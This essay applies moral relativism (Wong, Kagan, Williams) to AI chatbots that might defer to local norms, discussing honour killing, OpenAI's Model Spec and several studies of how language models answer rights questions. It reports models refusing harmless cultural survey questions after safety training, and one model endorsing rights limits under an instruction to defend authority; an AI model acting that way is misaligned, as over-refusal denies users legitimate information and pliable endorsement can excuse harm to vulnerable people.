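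Wong might appeal to what he calls accommodation. He argues that because some serious moral disagreements are inevitable, every adequate morality must include a commitment to peaceful and non-coercive relationships with people who disagree with us. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he derives this partly from morality's function of promoting cooperation. Accommodation therefore gives neighbours of different religions a good reason not to fight, but it gives A less reason to spare the hill people, with whom A has no need to cooperate and no moral disagreement.

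Another answer is that trade and migration now connect almost everyone, so a society that attacks outsiders usually harms people it depends on. This is true of most countries, but the argument applies to people only because they are useful to others. The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal, don't trade with anyone and drive visitors away. Killing them to take their island would be an atrocity even though it would not disrupt cooperation among anyone else.

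### Thin and thick constraints

This leaves the relativist with a dilemma. Under a thin constraint, a code's validity depends only on how well it serves the society that lives by it. A relativist can defend thin constraints without making moral assumptions, because she can investigate whether a society is stable and its members are doing well. But thin constraints allow A to kill the hill people.

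A thick constraint requires a code to protect everyone it affects, including people outside the society. This rules out a code that permits the massacre, but people in A can ask why their code should protect the hill people. If the relativist answers that the hill people's lives matter as much as anyone else's, whatever A's code says, she has made an objective moral claim. People who accept slavery or genocide usually deny that claim.

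A follower of Wong could say that this is a claim about morality's function, not a moral claim. We can call a blunt knife a bad knife without moralising. But by the same standard, a sword that cuts through a passer-by at one stroke is a good sword. To show that A's morality is defective as a morality, she would have to show that moralities have the function of protecting outsiders. Wong uses psychology, anthropology and evolutionary biology to identify morality's functions, and these probably would not support this one, since many moralities have helped groups to cooperate against other groups. If she says that morality's real function is wider than this, she seems to be making a moral claim about what moralities ought to do.

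A relativist could instead require that a code be justifiable to the people it governs, without relying on falsehoods. She might derive this requirement from cooperation, because a person who obeys only from fear of violence isn't really cooperating. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article makes the related point that moral truth surely can't emerge from just any conditions, for example from coercion or oppression, and says that Wong needs to say more about this.

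The requirement would deal with an owner who defends slavery by claiming that some people are slaves by nature. It is less effective against one who truthfully tells his slave that he keeps her because he is stronger and she makes him money. The relativist will say that he has explained what he is doing without justifying it, because he has given the slave no reason to accept it. But the owner doesn't think he owes her such a reason. The hill people present a further problem, because A's code doesn't govern them. If the relativist says that a code must be justifiable to everyone it affects, she is assuming that A owes the hill people a justification.

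She might also call people in A arbitrary for cherishing a child born in the valley and killing one born in the hills. They will answer that the valley child is theirs. This answer is not unreasonable, and Wong's own theory allows for special duties to family. But while parents may feed their own child before a neighbour's, they may not kill the neighbour's child to get more food. The relativist has to explain why not, and the obvious explanation is that the neighbour's child has a claim on them too.

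A relativist would do better to accept an objective moral truth about atrocities. She could say that no society may kill or enslave people merely because doing so suits its members, even if its moral code allows it, and still be a relativist about other questions, such as how to rank individual rights and community.

This creates a problem for the relativist, because the usual argument for her view starts from disagreements that would survive full information and good reasoning. The outsider's disagreement with people in A about the hill people is stipulated to be of this kind. If such disagreements show that there is no objective truth about what adults owe their parents, it is hard to see why they don't show the same about the massacre. So the relativist can't apply the argument to every such disagreement. She has to explain why it works only for some, perhaps by relying, as Wong does,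 on cases where each side can see that the other is reasonable.

### Whether a limited relativism is still relativism

A view that limits which moralities can be valid is still relativist by Wong's definition. In his 2023 book, Wong contrasts relativism with universalism, "the view that there is a single true or most justified morality", and someone can reject universalism while believing that every true morality forbids genocide.

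A relativist who believes that genocide is wrong whatever anyone's code says is a moral objectivist, at least about genocide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes mixed views like this for giving a rather disunified picture of morality, since some moral judgments are true absolutely and others only relative to a society. That may be a defect in the theory, but the relativist can still condemn atrocities, and meets the objection by agreeing with the critic about the cases the critic raised.

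A relativist might prefer to say that even "genocide is wrong" is true only relative to codes, and that it just happens to be true relative to every valid one. Some objectivists will find this too weak. Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, points out that even if all actual societies accepted the same code, its principles would still be contingent for a relativist, because societies could have accepted something else. Constraints that come from human nature are more secure, because they would still hold if every society approved of slavery. But they depend on what human beings are like, so they won't satisfy a critic who thinks genocide would be wrong among any creatures that could be killed.

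A universalist may question why we need relativism, since she could hold that one principle applies to everyone, namely that a society must meet the universal constraints and that people should otherwise follow its norms. A and B would then differ as England and France differ about which side of the road to drive on. Wong replies that the differences he means come from "local criteria", which express a group's own priorities among values and don't follow from any universal principle. The universalist can answer that it is objectively permissible to rank those values either way. This dispute matters a good deal to moral theory but very little to the objection about atrocities, because both sides agree that some practices are wrong everywhere.

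The practices that fall just within the limits matter more. Wong's 2023 book discusses female genital cutting, which many people regard as an atrocity. If some form of it turned out to be compatible with cooperation and individual flourishing, then on Wong's theory the group's norms would determine whether it was wrong in that group. A girl there who said it was wrong might be mistaken.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article raises a similar problem about a few Confucian families who reject some values of the individualistic society they live in. It suggests that Wong would not call them mistaken, because they also belong to the Confucian tradition, and their values are correct by its standards. But a girl who simply doesn't want anyone to cut her may not belong to any tradition whose standards support her.

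## What an AI that defers to local norms would have to say

The girl might ask a chatbot her question. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer moral questions from people all over the world, and their developers could have them defer to local norms. One reason to do so is that the models learn largely from text that reflects the opinions of people in rich Western countries, and people elsewhere may not want those opinions presented to them as the truth. But a model that defers to local norms may have to tell someone in A that the brother did nothing wrong.

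### Whose norms decide the answer

"Local norms" could mean the norms of the society where the killing happened, or those of the person who asks about it. A developer could also have the system answer everyone by the developer's own code, or let local norms decide only where no basic right is at stake. (The developer here is the company that trains the model, though a business that builds an app on the model can often change its answers too.)

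Suppose three people ask the same system, "Was the killing in A wrong?" They are a man in A who accepts the custom, the woman in A who opposes it, and the outsider in B. The system has accurate information about both codes and about what each user thinks, and it has to give a verdict.

| Whose norms decide | Man in A who accepts the custom | Woman in A who opposes it | Outsider in B |
|---|---|---|---|
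| Those of the people judged | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Those of the user's society | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| The user's own | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The developer's, if they forbid such killings | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Local norms above a floor that protects life | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A system that defers to the norms of the people it is judging gives the same verdicts as agent relativism. It gives everyone the same answer, so nobody can accuse it of flattery. But when the woman in A asks about a custom she finds monstrous, the system tells her she is mistaken, and it tells the outsider the same.

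If the system defers to the user, its verdicts match those of appraiser relativism. But an appraiser relativist judges everybody by one code, while the system changes codes whenever it changes users. It may tell the outsider that the killing was wrong and a minute later tell the brother's friend that it wasn't. This policy is most dangerous before the killing, because if the brother asks whether it would be wrong to kill his sister, the system goes by his norms and answers that it wouldn't.

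An AI that follows its developer's norms would condemn the killing no matter who asks. But the only local norms it defers to are those where the company is based, and a company based in A could train its system to give everyone the opposite answer. An AI with a floor, a minimum standard that applies everywhere, would also condemn the killing but would defer to local norms on other questions. Its advice on what adults owe their elderly parents, for example, would depend on where the family lives, whereas a system that followed the developer's code would give sons in A and B the same advice.

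Any policy that relies on local norms also needs a rule for people who move. Suppose a family from A has settled in B, and the daughter asks whether her parents may choose her husband. The system could apply the norms of the place where she lives or those of the place her family comes from, which is Kagan's distinction between location and membership. If it chooses by family origin, it applies A's custom to her because of who her parents are.

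### Reporting a norm, endorsing it and helping someone act on it

If a user asks whether A's code permits the killing, the right answer is yes. An objectivist would agree, because that answer only describes what people in A accept. Calling the killing permissible, however, endorses it. An app could also help someone carry out the killing without taking any moral position, for example by finding the sister's new address for her brother.

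Accurate reports of a society's norms matter even when the norms are terrible. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the UK Home Office has piloted language models to draft and summarise information about asylum seekers' countries of origin. If such a model played down A's custom, whether to respect A or to avoid an offensive subject, an official might send a daughter back to her family.

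The same sentence can be used to report a norm or to endorse it. "In A, a family may kill a daughter who marries against its wishes" could come from an anthropologist describing the custom or from the daughter's brother defending it. Williams found the same ambiguity in the remark that human sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti. An AI system can avoid it by adding that most people in A accept the custom, if most of them do.

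A developer might therefore have the system report norms without giving verdicts. Asked whether the killing was wrong, it would answer that A's code permits it and B's forbids it. The permission argument doesn't apply to this answer, because the system hasn't called the killing permissible. But the woman in A already knows what her neighbours think, and she asked whether the killing was wrong. And if the system readily calls theft wrong but only lists opinions when asked about killing daughters, users may conclude that decent people disagree about whether such killings are wrong.

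### Whether a system with no standards can condemn anything

The standard relativist reply is that a relativist can condemn an atrocity by her own standards. An AI that only defers to local norms can't do this, because it has no standards of its own. Relativists were writing about people, so the point about AI is an inference from their view.

The system does have a standard, which is to follow local norms, but that standard contains nothing about killing. It leads the system to approve of a killing under A's norms and condemn the same killing under B's. The system is like an interpreter at a meeting between the outsider and the brother. The interpreter translates both the outsider's condemnation and the brother's reply that he did his duty, but neither judgment is the interpreter's own.

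The symmetry charge is a stronger objection to a deferential system than to a person. A truth relativist can at least reject the brother's judgment by her own code, but the system makes both judgments and has no code of its own by which to reject either.

Language models may not have standards in the way a person does. On Prinz's theory, for example, a moral judgment expresses a sentiment, and it is doubtful that a model has sentiments about the daughter. In that case, even a system that follows the developer's code only passes on the developer's condemnation. But that doesn't make deference any better. People can use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, to condemn slaveholders even though a document has no sentiments, because its text is the same whoever reads it. A system needs standards of its own only in the sense that its answer about the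 killing doesn't change with the user.

Relativism doesn't require anyone to build a deferential system. An appraiser relativist who works for a developer can give the model her own moral code. If she thinks she has to defer to local norms, she has added to her relativism the rule of tolerance that Williams criticised. Objectivists may want a system to defer on many questions, because they doubt that a technology company is good at finding moral truths or think that people should make up their own minds.

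### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how the company wants ChatGPT and its other models to behave, gives a reason of this kind when it says that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the *Model Spec* says the model should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

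OpenAI makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or whether slavery should be legal, the model should "clearly state these are wrong". This sets a minimum standard, and critics of relativism would have chosen the same two examples. The rule doesn't mention honour killing, which surely ought to count as a violation of a fundamental right. Somebody at OpenAI, or the model itself, still has to decide that it does.

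OpenAI also gives an example about jirgas, the councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. It approves of an answer that explains why communities value them and mentions that some of their rulings have been criticised for conflicting with human rights standards. It disapproves of an answer that adds that modern courts should probably replace them. This seems reasonable for a general question about jirgas. But some jirgas in Pakistan have ordered honour killings. If a user asks whether such a ruling was right, the exception for fundamental rights should apply, and it isn't enough to reply that the ruling drew criticism.

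The whole rule about moral questions is a default, which users and businesses can explicitly override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies. Taken by itself, the rule would let a business in A have the model defend the custom, though OpenAI's separate rules on hateful and extremist content might prevent this. Users and businesses cannot, however, override OpenAI's ban on using its models to facilitate serious violence, including genocide, torture and forced labour.

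OpenAI also tells its models not to avoid controversial subjects, because refusing to discuss them "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Neutrality can have a similar effect. In A, where the custom is the status quo, a model that describes the custom without taking a stance gives the woman no support against it.

The version with these rules dates from October 2025. The company revised the document in August 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list some small edits but no change to the rules on moral questions. In the 2025 version, the company acknowledged that its models did not yet fully behave as the document describes.

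### Whether less Western models endorse more violations of rights

One worry about deference is that a model which reflects more of the world's opinions will also reflect more of its prejudices. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested this in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (the acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They had five models answer questions from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, politics and the family, and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries. GPT-3.5 was closest overall to Western and democratic countries, and BLOOM, trained on text in 46 languages, leaned towards them least.

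Three language models then classified whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration, and did the same for three regional documents. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the models labeled it one.

| Model | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration (South-East Asia) | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
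| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. But their figures show this only in comparison with GPT-4, and only under the Universal Declaration and the African Charter. GPT-3.5, the most Western model, did about as well as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and worse than BLOOM under the three regional documents, though sometimes only slightly. A Western outlook probably doesn't explain GPT-4's better results, since GPT-3.5 is just as Western and comes from the same company.

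The judging also adds considerable noise. The judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so each helped to grade its own answers. When two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, the judges agreed with the final human verdict on 91% of them. But a judge that never found a violation would have scored about 85%, because the judges found violations in only about one answer in seven.

Some of the supposed violations were descriptions of abuses, not endorsements of them. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that the authorities "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from running, and the judges counted this against them because excluding candidates violates political rights. Scoring answers this way treats a truthful report of an abuse as a violation. Other answers were real endorsements, as when Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children isn't a real man.

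The researchers asked these models for an answer without telling them to defer to anyone, so the study measures what the models say by default. All five models are now old. The study gives little reason to think that a model will endorse atrocities if its developers train it on more of the world's languages.

### Whether the language and the instructions change the answer

A system might favour a user's local norms without anyone planning it, if its moral answers change with the language of the question. To test this, Samway and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, and translated them into seven other languages. In some scenarios, the country had declared an emergency because of civil unrest or a natural disaster. They gave the scenarios to eleven models between June and October 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored the written answers from 1 (strongly rejects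 the limit) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

Most models endorsed the limits significantly more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 varied most, from 2.8 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. So the same model may give different verdicts on the same measure depending on the user's language. Samway and colleagues didn't ask people in China or India what they thought of the scenarios, so these differences may not reflect deference to the user's society. The models may instead be less careful in languages in which they have had less safety training.

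Instructions had an even larger effect. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to act as a staunch defender of government authority, its average rose from 2.3 to nearly 5, meaning it strongly endorsed almost everything. Claude Sonnet 4, from the developer Anthropic, stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. How far a model defers to whoever writes its instructions evidently depends on how its developer trained it.

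These scores don't measure willingness to excuse atrocities. Models endorsed more limits during natural disasters, and restricting people's movements during a flood can be right. The scoring was also rough. When two people scored 100 of the answers, they chose the same number only 56% of the time, though they were rarely more than one point apart.

### Benchmarks that reward agreement with local opinion

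Some researchers test whether models match the moral opinions of particular countries. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) gave 20 models a country and a topic, such as divorce in Jordan. Each model had to recall the country's norms, reason about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable in that culture, and score it from −1 (never acceptable) to 1 (always acceptable). The researchers compared the scores with national averages from two international surveys. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a correlation of 0.90 with the larger survey. Across all the models, the correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world.

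This is a useful test of how well models report local norms, but Mohammadi and colleagues call it a test of moral alignment, which suggests that a good model would share those norms. Any distance from the national average counts as an error, whatever the topic. Every model rated wife beating strongly negative, with an average of −0.87. If people in some country averaged −0.5, a developer who wanted a better result would have to train the model to rate wife beating as more acceptable there. That change would make the ratings more accurate as reports of local opinion, but it would be a change for the worse if users took them as the model's own moral judgment.

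The national averages are also poor evidence of what people think. The researchers scored anyone who declined to answer as zero, halfway between "never" and "always" justifiable. A woman who was afraid to answer a question about wife beating would count as half accepting it. Even an accurate average hides disagreement, as Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge. If a system defers to the average opinion in A, a woman who opposes the custom has almost no influence on what it tells her.

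Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, found that models often refuse to give such reports. They asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Models trained to follow instructions, which usually includes training to refuse some requests, refused 23.9% of the questions on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence and gender equality, and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Only 29 of the questions were sensitive, so the exact figures don't mean much.

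Models refused sensitive questions less often and matched the surveys better when the researchers asked how an average Jordanian, say, would respond than when the models had to imagine being Jordanian. This fits the distinction between reporting and endorsing, since a model can describe other people's opinions without speaking as if it shared them. But the models' answers also moved closer to each country's average and matched the range of opinion within it less well.

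When questioned in Arabic, the models also gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries 66.5% of the time, although people in those countries answered the surveys quite differently. A system that tried to defer to Jordanian norms in an Arabic conversation might instead follow a general "Arab" norm that no particular society accepts.

Zahraei and colleagues found that models answered questions about gender equality readily but often disagreed with local opinion. They classify this disagreement as a bias that training on data from the region might correct, but take no position on whether models should express the values in the surveys. An answer that differs from local opinion is a mistake the developer should correct if the question is what most people in a country believe about women, but the developer may prefer to leave it unchanged if the question is whether women are men's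 equals.

### Whose rights, and whose reading of them

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the obvious place for a developer who wants a floor to start. It protects the right to life and the right to marry by free consent, and A's custom violates both.

Critics ask whose rights these are. Herskovits raised this worry before the United Nations adopted the Declaration in 1948, when European powers still ruled most of Africa. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote, partly because of the article on marriage. People in A could complain that a foreign company is using a foreign document to tell them how to run their families.

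One reply is that governments in other regions have since written their own human rights documents. According to Zhou and colleagues, the African Charter gives more weight to the rights of groups, and the Arab and South-East Asian documents to state sovereignty and local values, but all support dignity and equality. They all protect life and forbid slavery. Their differences still affect many other questions, as the models' results show. BLOOM had the most violations under the Universal Declaration but the second-fewest, after GPT-4, under the Arab and African Charters. A developer could limit the floor to what all the documents protect.

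Someone still has to interpret these declarations. The South-East Asian declaration allows the state to take a life in accordance with law, so a government in A that legalised the custom might claim that the killings comply. Most lawyers would reject this claim, but the developer needs a reading that rules it out.

Broad readings cause more trouble than evasive ones. The judges in the study by Zhou and colleagues counted it as a violation when GPT-3.5 agreed that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility. The two researchers who checked the judges disagreed on 12% of the answers, including whether someone who doesn't want drug addicts as neighbours is violating human rights or expressing a preference. A floor that covered all this would be closer to a complete moral code and would put the system at odds with many of its users in both A and B.

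This is a good argument for having few universal moral standards, but not for having none. The researchers disagreed about neighbours, not about whether a family may kill its daughter. People can be unsure exactly where a right ends and still be certain that some acts violate it.

Critics can also ask what justifies even a narrow floor if A rejects it. An objectivist will say that killing the daughter is wrong whatever A's code permits, and that the floor states this fact. An appraiser relativist will say that the floor expresses her own code, which she is entitled to apply to everyone. Wong's and Copp's constraints based on what a society needs would leave the hill people unprotected, although they might seem more neutral. So the developer can't justify the floor without relying on a moral judgment that some people in A reject.

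It is a serious matter for one company to make that judgment for users all over the world. But if the company defers, it still has to decide whose opinions count as A's norms, and that decision favours either the brother or the woman who opposes the custom. Having no floor is also riskier than having one that is too strict, because without a floor the system may assure a man that he would do nothing wrong by killing his sister, while an overly strict floor gives some people in A an answer they find insulting but can ignore.

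The comparison is less helpful to the girl who doesn't want to be cut. A floor that covers only killing and slavery leaves her question to local norms, and the system may tell her that the practice is acceptable where she lives. To give her a different answer, the developer has to extend the floor to bodily injury and decide which forms of cutting it covers and whether a parent's consent is enough. The developer is then interpreting rights on a question that divides her own community, but leaving the question to local norms would support those who want to cut her.
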